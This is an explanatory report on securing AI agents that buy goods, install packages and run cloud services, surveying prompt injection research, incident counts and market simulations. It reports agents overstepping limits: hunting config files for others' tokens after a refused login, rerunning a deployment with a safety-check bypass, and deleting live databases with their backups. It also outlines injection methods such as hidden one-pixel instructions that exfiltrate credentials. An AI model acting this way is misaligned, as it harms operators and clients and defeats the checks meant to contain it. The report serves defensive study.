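# Securing AI agents that buy, install software and use cloud services without human review

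## What these agents do and what human review used to catch

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act as well as answer. If someone asks for a supplier of desk lamps, a chatbot replies with text, while an agent with a web browser and a company purchasing account can buy the lamps. Companies use agents to compare suppliers and place orders, to write software and install the packages it needs, and to operate rented computers in the cloud, often with no person checking each step. Securing such an agent means limiting the harm it can do when someone misleads it or when it goes wrong on its own. People used to do part of this work, without thinking of it as security, when a buyer read an order before sending it or a developer read a command before running it.

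### Two ordinary tasks

Suppose an office manager asks a purchasing agent to find forty desk lamps for at most 30 euros each, delivered by the end of the month. The agent's model can only produce text. The software around it, called the harness, sends it the request and a list of tools, which are functions the harness can run, such as searching the web, sending an email or submitting an order form. The model replies with a short piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in its inputs. If the model chooses a web search, the harness runs it, adds the results to the text the model has already received, and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model returns a final answer or the harness stops it.

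A dozen turns of this loop can cover most of a buyer's routine work. AlixPartners' *The Future Of Procurement* (2026), an article by a consultancy that advises purchasing departments, says current agents can scan past spending, list suppliers, request quotes, compare bids and flag oddities in contracts. To place the order, the agent also needs a credential, which is a password, key or token that a service accepts as proof of who is making a request and what they may do. Here it might be a login to the supplier's shop with a payment card on file. Even after checking the credential, the shop can't tell whether the office manager wanted these lamps.

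A coding agent works by the same loop. Suppose a developer asks it to build a small web application for booking meeting rooms and put it online by this evening. The agent's main tool is a shell, the command line through which it can run almost any program on the machine. It writes some files, then runs a package manager, which downloads dependencies (software packages that other people wrote) from a registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Installing a package can immediately run its author's code on the developer's machine. Finally, the agent uses a key to log in to a cloud platform, where it creates a server, a database and a public address. If that key also gives access to the company's live systems, a mistaken command can alter or delete them.

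Supplier sites, payment services, package registries and cloud platforms are external infrastructure, meaning systems that the agent's operator (the person or company running it) does not fully control. The operator can rewrite the harness but cannot edit a supplier's web page or vet every upload to a registry, and may not be able to reverse a payment. The agent therefore takes in text and code written by strangers, and some of its actions affect outside systems in ways the operator cannot undo.

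### How far companies have gone

Agents are much more widely used for coding than for purchasing. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 12,794 new projects on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code. They looked for traces of coding agents, such as configuration files or changes that name an agent as author. They estimate that 72 to 76 percent of projects created after 29 August 2025 contain such traces, compared with 26 to 33 percent of older projects. The sample leaves out small and obscure projects, and many of the new ones are themselves AI tools, so the share for software in general could be much lower. The traces also don't show whether a person was watching while the agent worked.

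Surveys of companies give lower numbers but the same order. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June 2026. About two in ten said that their organizations had moved past trials of coding agents and were scaling them. The survey also asked about agents of all kinds by business function, and IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* notes that supply chain and inventory management came in at 5 percent, roughly half the figure for software engineering. Supply chain is a wider category than purchasing, but AlixPartners' survey of procurement chiefs gave a similar result, with about 5 percent having fully deployed AI across procurement and 60 percent planning or piloting it.

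Purchasing departments seem to want human approval of AI decisions, but many have not fully defined when it is required. In research by Ivalua (2026), a seller of procurement software, and the analysts Ardent Partners, 63 percent of respondents called human approval of critical decisions non-negotiable. The research firm Gartner surveyed 213 procurement executives, according to *Cost is where AI delivers the least value in procurement* (Gibson, 2026). MHL News' *AI Not Reducing Purchasing Cost for Supply Chain* reports that only 18 percent of them had fully defined when AI may act alone and when a person must approve. The two figures come from different samples, so they can't be compared directly. Still, requiring human approval does little until a company specifies which decisions need it.

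### What a pause could catch

An approval point is a step at which an action waits until a person allows or refuses it. The idea dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* used "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access to an object. Its stated purpose was to provide "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access."

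That judgment works best on errors visible in the action itself, provided the person knows something the agent does not. A buyer notices an order for 400 lamps instead of 40, or last year's delivery address. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, adapts real coding cases from its internal log of agent misbehaviour in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. One user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work within a code project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, though the user may have meant only the copies on one machine. Another user typed "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it without checking whose it was. In both cases the user probably knew the missing fact and could have spotted the problem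 by glancing at the command.

Human review was never much use against problems that aren't visible in the action being approved. A developer who types an install command sees the package's name and perhaps its version. Hardly anyone reads the thousands of lines of code behind the name, so a malicious package with a plausible name passes a human check about as easily as an automated one. Similarly, a buyer who looks at a supplier's certificates and customer reviews can miss forgeries because they look much like real ones. Reviewers also become less attentive over time. In March 2026 Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, still asked its user by default before it ran commands or changed files, and Anthropic described the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people who click "approve" all day stop looking closely at what they approve.

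Removing human review therefore adds the most risk where the agent lacks context, and rather less where the danger is hidden in a package or a web page. It also lets mistakes spread further, because a developer who trusts a bad package does so once, while an agent can repeat the same choice in every project it sets up that day.

It is hard to measure from outside how many people still pause to check an agent's actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) that customers' agents made through its public interface. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of them, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. These figures are uncertain because Claude classified the calls and Anthropic could not see how its customers' wider systems worked. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering and only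 a few percent each from finance and e-commerce, so the averages are weak evidence about purchasing. The data also end in early 2026. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, reported that from 14 August new sessions on most plans would start in a mode where a model separate from the agent, instead of the user, allows or blocks actions.

### Three routes to harm

An agent can cause harm because an outsider steers it, because it makes a mistake on its own, or because it knowingly exceeds its task. Any of these can lead to a deleted database, but the remedies differ.

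Outsiders mostly steer agents by prompt injection. They place text where an agent will read it, and the agent follows that text as an instruction, although its user never gave it. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described this problem early on in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly pictured users attacking a chatbot directly. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a model which retrieves web pages or emails also takes in strangers' words, and that this blurs the line between data and instructions. In the agent's loop, the harness adds the supplier's page to the same text as the office manager's request, and nothing in that text enforces a difference between them. Training can make a model more likely to follow its user's instructions over a stranger's, but can't guarantee that it will.

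Greshake and colleagues demonstrated attacks on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and test applications they built on GPT-4. An attacker could plant instructions on a page that a search would find, send them by email, or put them in code that a programming assistant would import. Text on a web page that was invisible to human readers still changed what Bing Chat did. The researchers compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code from a stranger, and warned about future systems "that run with little oversight". Their experiments used models from early 2023 and cannot show how often such attacks succeed now, but the mechanism they described remains wherever an agent reads text from outside. An outsider can also change what an agent buys without planting instructions, by posting a false product review that the agent relies on.

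Agents can make harmful mistakes without an attacker's involvement. The agent that nearly cancelled the wrong job was guessing and had read no hostile text. Anthropic describes the typical honest mistake as misjudging the "blast radius", the range of things an action affects. The agent treats a resource as a private test copy when other people depend on it. There was also no attacker involved when a coding agent deleted data at the software company PocketOS.

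An agent knowingly exceeds its task when the text it has already read contains a limit and its next action goes around that limit. "Knowingly" need not imply anything about inner experience. In one case from Anthropic's log, a service refused an agent's login partway through a task, and the agent began searching configuration files for tokens from other people or tasks that might work. In another, a deployment command failed a safety check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic calls this behaviour "overeager" because the agent is still working on what the user asked for. It separately lists models that pursue goals of their own, which it said in March 2026 it did not currently see in practice. Both kinds of behaviour belong on this route because the agent passes a boundary that it had the information to respect.

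The three causes can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic classifies an incident in which an agent deleted shared branches after misreading an instruction as overeagerness, but it could also be called a mistake. The distinction matters when choosing controls because some address only certain causes. Scanning web pages for hidden instructions doesn't help when an agent picks the wrong task on its own, and clearer requests reduce guessing but don't stop an attacker. A control that blocks the harmful action works for all three causes, provided it detects that the action is harmful.

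### Borrowed authority

A stranger without a credential can spend a company's money by writing text that influences an agent that has one. Security engineers have long called a program in the agent's position a "confused deputy". Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, published in 1988, describes an accident about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept its compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. The engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing file was in the same directory. A user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to write debugging output to that file. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler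 overwrote the billing records.

Hardy argued that the fault lay in how the system handed out authority. The compiler had authority from both the company and the user, and no way to indicate whose it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that one party tricks into using authority it holds from another. *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), an article by the security company Semgrep, observes that AI agents fit this description closely. For example, an agent takes an account number from a supplier's page and pays with the buyer's credential, and the payment service checks only the credential. An agent is also easier to confuse than Tymshare's compiler, because the compiler took a file name from its user, while an agent can take whole instructions in plain prose from anyone whose text it reads.

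Hardy rejected the idea of having the compiler refuse certain file names, because someone would have to add every new sensitive file to the list. The system's rules for opening a file had already grown to fourteen "ands" and "ors". He preferred a capability, a reference that both identifies one object and authorizes its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the user's own output file, and the compiler would write there without looking up a file name. For the lamp order, the agent would similarly get a token that can pay only one seller, up to a fixed sum, instead of the company card. An attacker could still inject text telling the agent to pay someone else, but the agent would have no means of doing so.

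This is part of the broader principle of least privilege, under which a person or program should have only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs it. It is one of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight design principles, which *Principles* (Levchenko, 2017) reproduces for a university security course. Their main reason for it was that it "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", and it limits the damage from an attacker just as well. Another of the eight is separation of privilege, under which an action requires two keys held by different parties, so that one deception or accident is not enough. An agent that both chooses the lamps and pays for them holds both keys, including the one previously held by the buyer who read the order before sending it.

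Least privilege is harder to apply to an agent than to a compiler, because it requires knowing what the task needs. Tymshare's compiler had to write to two files, but nobody can list in advance every package and cloud service that a booking application will need, so it is easier to grant too much access. Anthropic found that many users of Claude Code had given it blanket permission to run shell commands for convenience. An agent can also make bad choices within tight limits, such as ordering forty of the wrong lamp from the one approved seller without exceeding its 1,200-euro spending limit.

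## Listing what an agent can read, use and change

An agent's operator can list what the agent already has, even though nobody can predict everything its task will need. This inventory comes before any restriction, because the operator can't revoke a credential they don't know about. It covers who can write the text the agent reads, which credentials the agent can use, what it can change, and whether anyone can undo each change. The inventory should describe the agent as it runs today, which may differ a good deal from the original plan.

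### The four questions

An agent reads far more than web pages. A purchasing agent takes in quotes by email, and anyone can send an email. A coding agent reads bug reports, error messages and package documentation. Some agents also have a memory of notes saved from earlier tasks, so a stranger's text can reappear months later as the agent's own note. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a case in which a planted memory entry influences an agent's check of a supplier payment against company policy. The agent tells a finance clerk that the payment passed, and the clerk approves a fraudulent payment.

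The list of credentials should include those the agent could find as well as those it was given. A coding agent on a developer's machine can often read files that contain keys to other systems. Willison's collection *21 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* includes a 2025 demonstration by PromptArmor, a security company, against Google's coding tool Antigravity. An online guide to connecting two pieces of software contained instructions in letters one pixel high. The tool's model followed the instructions, collecting credentials and code from the user's workspace and using a browser to send them to a malicious site. Credentials can also pass between agents. In another of Sotiropoulos's examples, a coding assistant's powerful access token leaks to a second agent during a handover, and an outsider then gets that agent to delete a private code repository.

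What an agent can change depends more on its credentials than on the names of its tools. For example, an agent with only a shell can do whatever the keys on that machine allow. The list of what an agent can change should cover spending money, sending messages, publishing software and altering permissions, as well as changing files.

Whether someone can undo a change often depends on what else the agent can do. A company can restore a deleted database from a backup, unless the agent can delete the backup too. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes such a case at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent meant to work in a test environment deleted the company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. The recovery relied partly on a three-month-old copy stored elsewhere.

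### An inventory for two agents

Suppose a company runs a web application that 300 client firms use to book meeting rooms. Its purchasing agent buys office supplies and cloud services. Its maintenance agent updates the application's packages, fixes reported bugs and puts new versions online. A busy team set up both agents without much thought for security.

| | Purchasing agent | Maintenance agent |
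|---|---|---|
| Who can write the text it reads? | Staff; suppliers; people who post reviews; anyone who emails its mailbox | Developers; clients who report bugs; authors of packages and their documentation; anyone who can cause an entry in the error log |
| Which credentials did it receive? | Shop logins, a company card, a mailbox, an account for ordering cloud services | Access to the code, a key for putting new versions online |
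| Which others could it find? | Password-reset links that arrive in the mailbox | The database password in a settings file; a developer's administrator key on the same machine |
| What can it change? | Orders, payments, subscriptions; it can also send email in the company's name | Code, packages and the live application; with the keys it finds, the database and its backups |
| What might nobody be able to undo? | A payment to a fraudster, a signed commitment, a sent email | A leak of client data; deletion of the database together with its backups |

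The credentials an agent can find are the most likely to surprise the operator. The maintenance agent was given no permissions on the database, but it can delete the database with a credential it finds. The purchasing agent can use its mailbox to get into any account whose password can be reset through that address.

### Dangerous combinations

Most entries in the table are fairly harmless alone. For example, an agent that reads strangers' text but holds no secrets has nothing to leak. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The attacker needs all three because the attacker's text has to reach the model, the model has to reach the data, and the data has to get out. The third is easy to overlook. Willison points out that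 any tool that can make a web request can send out stolen data, even if it only loads an image. He also distrusts products that claim to catch 95 percent of attacks, since an attacker can keep rewording the instruction until one version gets through.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this idea and extends it beyond theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session (a run that starts with no earlier text):

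- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

"Change state" covers actions such as paying an invoice or deleting a file. If a task needs all three properties in a single session, Meta says the agent should not run autonomously and needs a person's approval or some other reliable check.

Both invented agents have [A], [B] and [C]. The operator could remove [A] from the purchasing agent by letting it order only from a catalogue written by staff, but it could then no longer look for new suppliers. The operator could remove [B] by having the agent research prices in a browser with no logins or private files and leave the buying to someone else. Restricting [C] would mean having a person confirm each order the agent prepares, as in Meta's example of a travel assistant. Splitting the work into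 a research session and an ordering session helps only if the second session doesn't read free text from the first, because the notes could contain an instruction planted by a supplier.

The rule is harder to apply to the maintenance agent. Meta's closest example is an internal coding agent that can change live systems but reads only data filtered by author. For the booking application, such a filter would exclude clients' bug reports and much package documentation, which the maintenance agent needs.

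### Damage with no hostile text

Willison's trifecta concerns data theft, so it does not cover an agent tricked into ordering 400 lamps. Meta's rule does, but people can overestimate the protection it gives. Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a repost, describes a diagram that labels every pair of properties "Safe". Yet an agent with [A] and [C] and no access to anything sensitive could still add a malicious package to code that developers later put online.

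The larger gap in both is that an agent can do serious damage even when everything it has read is trustworthy. Meta warns that satisfying the rule does not protect against agents' mistakes or excessive privileges. Its internal coding agent complies by reading only filtered data, but it could still delete a live database by mistake.

Halamish and Tokarev, of the data-security company Cyera, tried to count such cases. They gathered 7,246 public records from September 2023 to May 2026, drawing on incident databases, research, the security press and online discussions. They used a series of prompts to the model Claude Opus 4.7 to clean the records, identify damage by agents and sort it into groups, and a research team reviewed the results by hand. They report 344 verified cases relevant to companies, including 188 in which an AI system caused direct harm without an outside attacker.

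Cyera, a vendor, collected the 188 cases, and they don't show how often agents cause damage, because nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble in the same period and many companies never publish their accidents. The figures are also inconsistent. Halamish and Tokarev elsewhere describe the 188 as cases that involved live company systems, and their three main categories add up to 218, which matches neither total. They found only 27 cases from January to November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, which could reflect wider use of agents, more reporting, or both. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) also belongs to a series that accompanied the launch of a product it sells, Agent Guardian.

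Deletion of data or code was the largest subgroup, with 65 cases. Individual cases are more useful than the total for drawing up an inventory. In one, a user reported that Claude Code had created a new Google Cloud project, with billing attached, without authorization. An inventory limited to existing accounts would have missed the agent's ability to create new projects.

### Ranking the actions

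An inventory of any real agent soon becomes too long to treat every entry alike. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Cyber Security Centre and five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. The ranking below splits impact into the size of the loss and the number of outsiders affected. It leaves out likelihood because an attacker chooses which action to trigger and may well choose a rare one. Likelihood matters for honest mistakes, so an operator with good records could add it.

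| Rank | Action | Loss in a bad case | Can someone undo it? | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maintenance agent deletes the live database and its backups | Most of the booking business | No | 300 client firms |
| 2 | Maintenance agent puts a malicious package online | Stolen client data and the cost of cleaning up | They can remove the package but not recall the data | 300 client firms |
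| 3 | Purchasing agent pays a fraudster | €10,000, the payment limit | Sometimes, if the bank acts quickly | The real supplier, if it goes unpaid |
| 4 | Purchasing agent commits to a year of cloud services | €36,000 | Only if the provider agrees | None |
| 5 | Purchasing agent rents servers by the hour | Grows until someone stops it | They can stop further charges | None |
| 6 | Purchasing agent orders the wrong lamps | €1,200 | Usually, by returning them | One seller |
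| 7 | Maintenance agent breaks a test copy of the code | A few hours' work | Yes | None |

The order involves judgment. The fraudulent payment ranks above the larger cloud commitment because the company at least gets usable servers for its €36,000, but another company might swap the two. Putting the lamps near the top would be harder to defend, even though managers are used to checking order forms. The company can then use this ranking as a starting point for deciding who should approve each class of action.

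Small actions need a total as well as a unit price, because the relevant loss is the most an agent could spend before anyone looks. Fifty servers at €4 an hour, left running from five on Friday afternoon until nine on Monday morning, cost €12,800. Halamish and Tokarev list three separate bills of $47,000 from agents stuck in loops. One of those agents made 2.3 million calls to an outside service over a weekend.

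An operator can also lower an action's rank by limiting the damage it can do. If the operator moves the backups to an account that none of the agent's keys can open, deleting the database sets the business back a day's work instead of ruining it. Restricting what the keys allow has a similar effect.

### What official and industry lists ask for

OWASP, a non-profit community that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists ten risks for agents. OWASP (2025) released the current edition, titled "for 2026", in December 2025. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) describes the risks, several of which match lines in the inventory. "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Memory & Context Poisoning" concern the text an agent reads, "Identity & Privilege Abuse" concerns its credentials, and "Tool Misuse" and "Unexpected Code Execution" concern what it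 can do with them. "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities" covers tools and other components from third parties. Two risks arise between agents, through forged messages ("Insecure Inter-Agent Communication") or errors that spread ("Cascading Failures"). "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation" is about people who approve a harmful action because the agent explained it confidently, and "Rogue Agents" is about agents that depart from their purpose.

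Sotiropoulos recommends that organizations tightly restrict each tool, tie credentials to one workflow, fix the versions of outside components and log everything. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* reports a broader principle of "least agency", which gives an agent only the autonomy it needs. This goes further than least privilege, because two agents with the same credentials can differ in how much they are allowed to decide alone. Following the OWASP list is voluntary.

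Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* objects that OWASP built the list around attackers and gave little attention to accidents. The objection is partly fair, because most of the entries describe risks that depend on an attacker. But "Rogue Agents" includes a coding agent that deleted a production database at Replit, a software company, and Sotiropoulos's example of a cascading failure can start with a misreading.

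The six cyber agencies discuss accidents more fully. They sort risks into privilege, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. Under behaviour, they describe an agent that turns off security updates because its goal is to keep a server running. In their privilege scenario, an organization gives a purchasing agent, much like the invented one, broad access to finance, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only when it starts. An attacker who compromises a minor tool then gains all that access and approves payments, while the logs look normal. The agencies recommend keeping a register of approved agents and regularly comparing it with those actually running. An inventory needs the same upkeep, since one new tool can change several entries. The agencies' recommendations are general advice and impose no legal duty.

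NIST, the US standards institute, has not got as far. It is preparing "overlays", which adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to particular kinds of AI system. NIST describes the overlays as guidelines. Its project page is titled *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* because an executive order of September 2026 replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage. On 20 October 2026 the page still listed single agents and groups of agents as proposed uses, and its only draft overlay was an outline for predictive systems. According to DHInsights, a trade publication, the single-agent overlay would cover coding assistants such as the maintenance agent.

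ASD's ACSC and its partners give the strictest advice, which is that organizations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this literally could let the maintenance agent work on a test copy and the purchasing agent order lamps under a low spending limit. It would keep both agents away from the live application, the client data and the year-long cloud contract.

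## Comparing suppliers when suppliers write the evidence

An agent ordering lamps under a low spending limit is doing some of the lowest-risk work agents do, but it still has to choose a seller, and most of what it can read about the lamps comes from people who want to sell them. Human buyers have the same problem and learn to ignore some of what sellers tell them. An agent may ignore different things, and a seller who finds a sentence that persuades one agent can use it on every other agent that runs on the same model.

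### Where a seller can influence the choice

The purchasing agent searches a marketplace for desk lamps and gets a list of names and short descriptions. Some models favour the first result, so a seller benefits from ranking first. The agent then opens the listings, where the seller controls almost every word. A seller can hide an instruction to the agent in the description (a prompt injection), praise the lamp in persuasive language, or claim a safety certificate that nobody issued.

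Next the agent asks several sellers for a quote. If it takes the first acceptable offer, the seller with the fastest automated reply wins before the others have answered. The marketplace may also have a shopping assistant that asks what the buyer wants. Suppose a sponsored lamp is the brightest and a rival lamp has a much longer warranty. The assistant asks whether brightness matters more than weight, the purchasing agent truthfully answers "brightness", and neither mentions the warranty.

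Hidden instructions and invented certificates are attacks, because the seller is giving orders to someone else's agent or lying to it. A true statement that a lamp is a best-seller is ordinary marketing, even if a model gives it far more weight than it deserves. A marketplace can ban a seller who forges certificates, and a scanner can look for hidden instructions. But when an agent gives a true statement too much weight, the seller has broken no rule, so the buyer has to correct the weakness in their own agent. The one-sided question falls somewhere in between, since every word is honest but the omission is deliberate.

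### A simulated market with 2025 models

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these routes in a simulated market where language models acted for both buyers and sellers. The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, invented up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent could search, exchange messages, receive order proposals and pay. Its score was the value of the request minus the price, and a purchase that missed any requirement had no value.

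Without manipulation, the commercial models did fairly well, beating a simple rule that picked the cheapest business with the right menu and ignored the extras. The researchers then added manipulative text to business descriptions. They used fake awards, false claims of many satisfied customers, warnings that rivals' food was unsafe, and two injected instructions, the stronger of which was disguised as an emergency alert about competitors.

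None of this had much effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also mostly resisted, although the stronger injection had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. But injected instructions often led GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, to send every payment to the manipulating business. The two small models also paid more to businesses with fake awards or fake popularity.

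Every model favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it in 60 to 100 percent of cases and almost never choosing the third. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed over quality, though for GPT-4.1 hiring contractors it was 4.5-fold (60 percent against 13.3 percent). Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that best resisted manipulation, took the first proposal every time in some conditions. Position in the search results mattered much less. Given three identical businesses, the stronger models chose each about equally often, though Qwen3-4B picked the one listed third in 57 to 67 percent of cases.

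When the researchers increased the number of search results in the restaurant market from three to a hundred, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest that an agent with a longer list contacts more unsuitable businesses, some of which reply early, and then accepts an early offer. If that's right, asking an agent to consider more suppliers could lead it to choose a worse one.

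These results are for models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones have since replaced. The speed test also measures only which offer won, not how much better a late offer would have to be to beat an early one.

### What a sentence is worth

In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) put a money value on this kind of influence. They showed a model two products with matching specifications, ratings and prices, and added one sentence to one of them. Then they raised that product's price in steps, up to 26 percent above the other's. The sentence's "price-equivalent" is the smallest premium at which the model chooses the product no more than half the time. They listed each product first in half the trials and added the sentence to each in half the trials, to keep position from distorting the result.

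The method reveals differences between sentences that seem equally persuasive when prices are equal. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product with the added sentence at least 95 percent of the time in six conditions. The premiums in those conditions ranged from 1.6 percent for "Only a few left in stock" on headphones to 21.4 percent for a claim to be the top seller with over 100,000 customers. An expert recommendation was worth 19.8 percent.

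The researchers didn't test lamps, but if the same premium applied to them, a seller could charge €29 for a lamp that a competitor sells for €24 and still win the order. The office manager's €30 limit wouldn't block the purchase, and the company would pay €200 extra for forty lamps.

Some of that premium may be reasonable. If 100,000 people really did buy a product, that is some evidence that it works, and a sensible buyer might pay a little more for it. The clearest evidence of bias is that GPT-4o accepted a 22.3 percent premium for headphones described as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" over headphones described as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", even though both descriptions state the same fact.

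The premiums differ so much between models that an operator can't apply one model's result to another. The expert recommendation carried a premium of 19.8 percent with GPT-4o but 1.6 percent with Claude Sonnet. A large premium can also mean that price has little effect on a model's choices. Amazon's Nova Micro chose the more expensive of two identical products 44 percent of the time when the difference was 10 percent, so it isn't surprising that it still chose a strongly promoted product at more than double the price. Buecheler and colleagues published in October 2026, but their main model was GPT-4o and most of the others were also old. The study is therefore better evidence of how to measure an agent's weaknesses than of how large they are in current models.

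### Repeated pressure, loaded questions and bad advice

A seller, or a group of sellers, can also influence an agent gradually. In *AgentLAB*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave shopping agents the goal of finding cheaper products that met the user's requirements, then planted text in search results and product descriptions to shift that goal towards quality or particular brands. Some of the text claimed that the user's preferences had changed, or cited an organization's procurement policy. Many of the additions looked harmless individually, but the agent encountered them on page after page.

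The table gives the percentage of attempts in which the attack succeeded. One defence repeated the user's request at every step. The other used a small separate model to check the text the agent retrieved for malicious instructions.

| Model behind the agent | No defence | Request repeated | Instruction detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 92.2 | 69.0 | 25.3 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 51.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 73.7 | 31.0 | 7.8 |
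| Llama-3.1 | 67.4 | 37.9 | 19.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15.8 | 10.3 | 15.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.3 |

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out within a few months of each other, so a model's age is a poor guide to its resistance. The detector helped weak models most and made no difference for Gemini or Claude. It looks for instructions, so it is unlikely to flag a sentence such as "9 out of 10 buyers keep it".

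A loaded question can steer a recommendation without any false or hidden text. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested this with pairs of invented products. In one example, one set of headphones was more comfortable, another was better on a different feature, and both had equally good batteries. A buyer who cares most about that other feature will still answer "comfort" when asked "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" A model that reads only this exchange will reasonably recommend the more comfortable set.

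Li ran 40 test cases with three kinds of questioner, using the model GPT-6 Sol to write the questions. A separate recommender, which did not know which product was sponsored, made the choice. It picked the sponsored product in 40 percent of cases after a neutral question, and also in 40 percent when the questioner knew that the platform would profit from that product but was told to stay helpful. The figure rose to 70 percent when the questioner was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's. Compared with neutral questions, these targeted questions made the outcome worse in 12 cases and better in none.

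The harm came from an explicit instruction to mislead, and Li does not claim that any real platform gives one. A recommender that used a fixed statistical formula was misled to about the same degree, so the cause is the missing information, and a better model would not necessarily avoid the problem. Checking whether the recommendation fits the conversation doesn't help much either. A reviewing model was given 20 of the targeted recommendations and rated all of them consistent with the buyer's answers, although it flagged that the questions had skipped an important trade-off when asked about that separately.

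Bad advice still easily misleads recent models. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra, to find the best of four offers for the same item and avoid the scam. The listings came from Facebook Marketplace and Kijiji and included real scams that the sites later removed. In one condition, a second model that knew the right answer posed as an outside adviser and argued for a wrong one. The share of correct choices fell by an average of 46 percentage points.

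The study included only ten of these shopping tasks, and few real fraudsters know exactly which offer the agent should choose. The models could usually tell good advice from bad when the researchers asked them to estimate the value of following it before they acted. However, they often didn't use this ability. Robinson and colleagues built a harness that makes the agent estimate this value every time and weighs the adviser's record against the agent's own ability. They report that it helps restore the agents' original performance.

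### What a good rating leaves out

Relying on a seller's ratings instead of its sales copy gave purchasing agents weak protection in the simulated market that Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*. GPT-4o played both the buyers and the sellers. Only the seller knew whether a product was of high or low quality, and it earned $6 for passing off a bad product as a good one, compared with $4 for selling a good one honestly. Buyers rated sellers afterwards.

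When asked about their plans before acting, all the sellers said they would take advantage of the last rounds, when a bad rating could no longer hurt them. Many also considered leaving and returning under a new name. A rating describes past sales, so an agent that trusts it can miss a seller that is about to disappear.

Adding a deposit made cheating less attractive. Sellers could put $8 in escrow (money held by the marketplace) to back a claim of high quality, and a buyer could challenge the claim for $1. A seller who lost a challenge ended up $2 worse off. Average counterfeit sales per run fell from 45.8 to 14.0, and buyers and honest trade both benefited. When the researchers told sellers that they were in a price war, however, deposits reduced deception only from 9.8 cases to 8.0. Deposits also depend on buyers being able to check quality easily after delivery, which is harder for the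 ten-year durability of a lamp's wiring than for its brightness.

Models also differ in how much weight they give ratings. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) had models choose between real Amazon sellers of the same product. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B gave more weight to price, while Mistral-Nemo gave more to ratings and feedback. Instructions could shift these priorities, though GPT-4.1-Nano did not always follow them. It picked the cheapest seller 48.4 percent of the time without guidance and 70 percent of the time when told to favour price. The models were mostly small and old, so a current one may follow the instruction more closely.

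### From shopping to procurement

All seven studies concern consumer shopping, mostly in simulations. None gave an agent a tender to run or a contract to negotiate, and only Lei and colleagues let buyers remember how earlier purchases had turned out. A company's purchasing could be safer than the experiments suggest, because many companies keep a list of approved suppliers and know the people who work for them. It could also be more dangerous, because a bid for a year of cloud services may run to a hundred pages, leaving plenty of room for hidden or slanted text, and a bad choice costs far more than a bad pair of headphones. The experiments show that these kinds of influence exist, but their percentages don't estimate how often a purchasing department would choose badly.

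### Controls on the comparison

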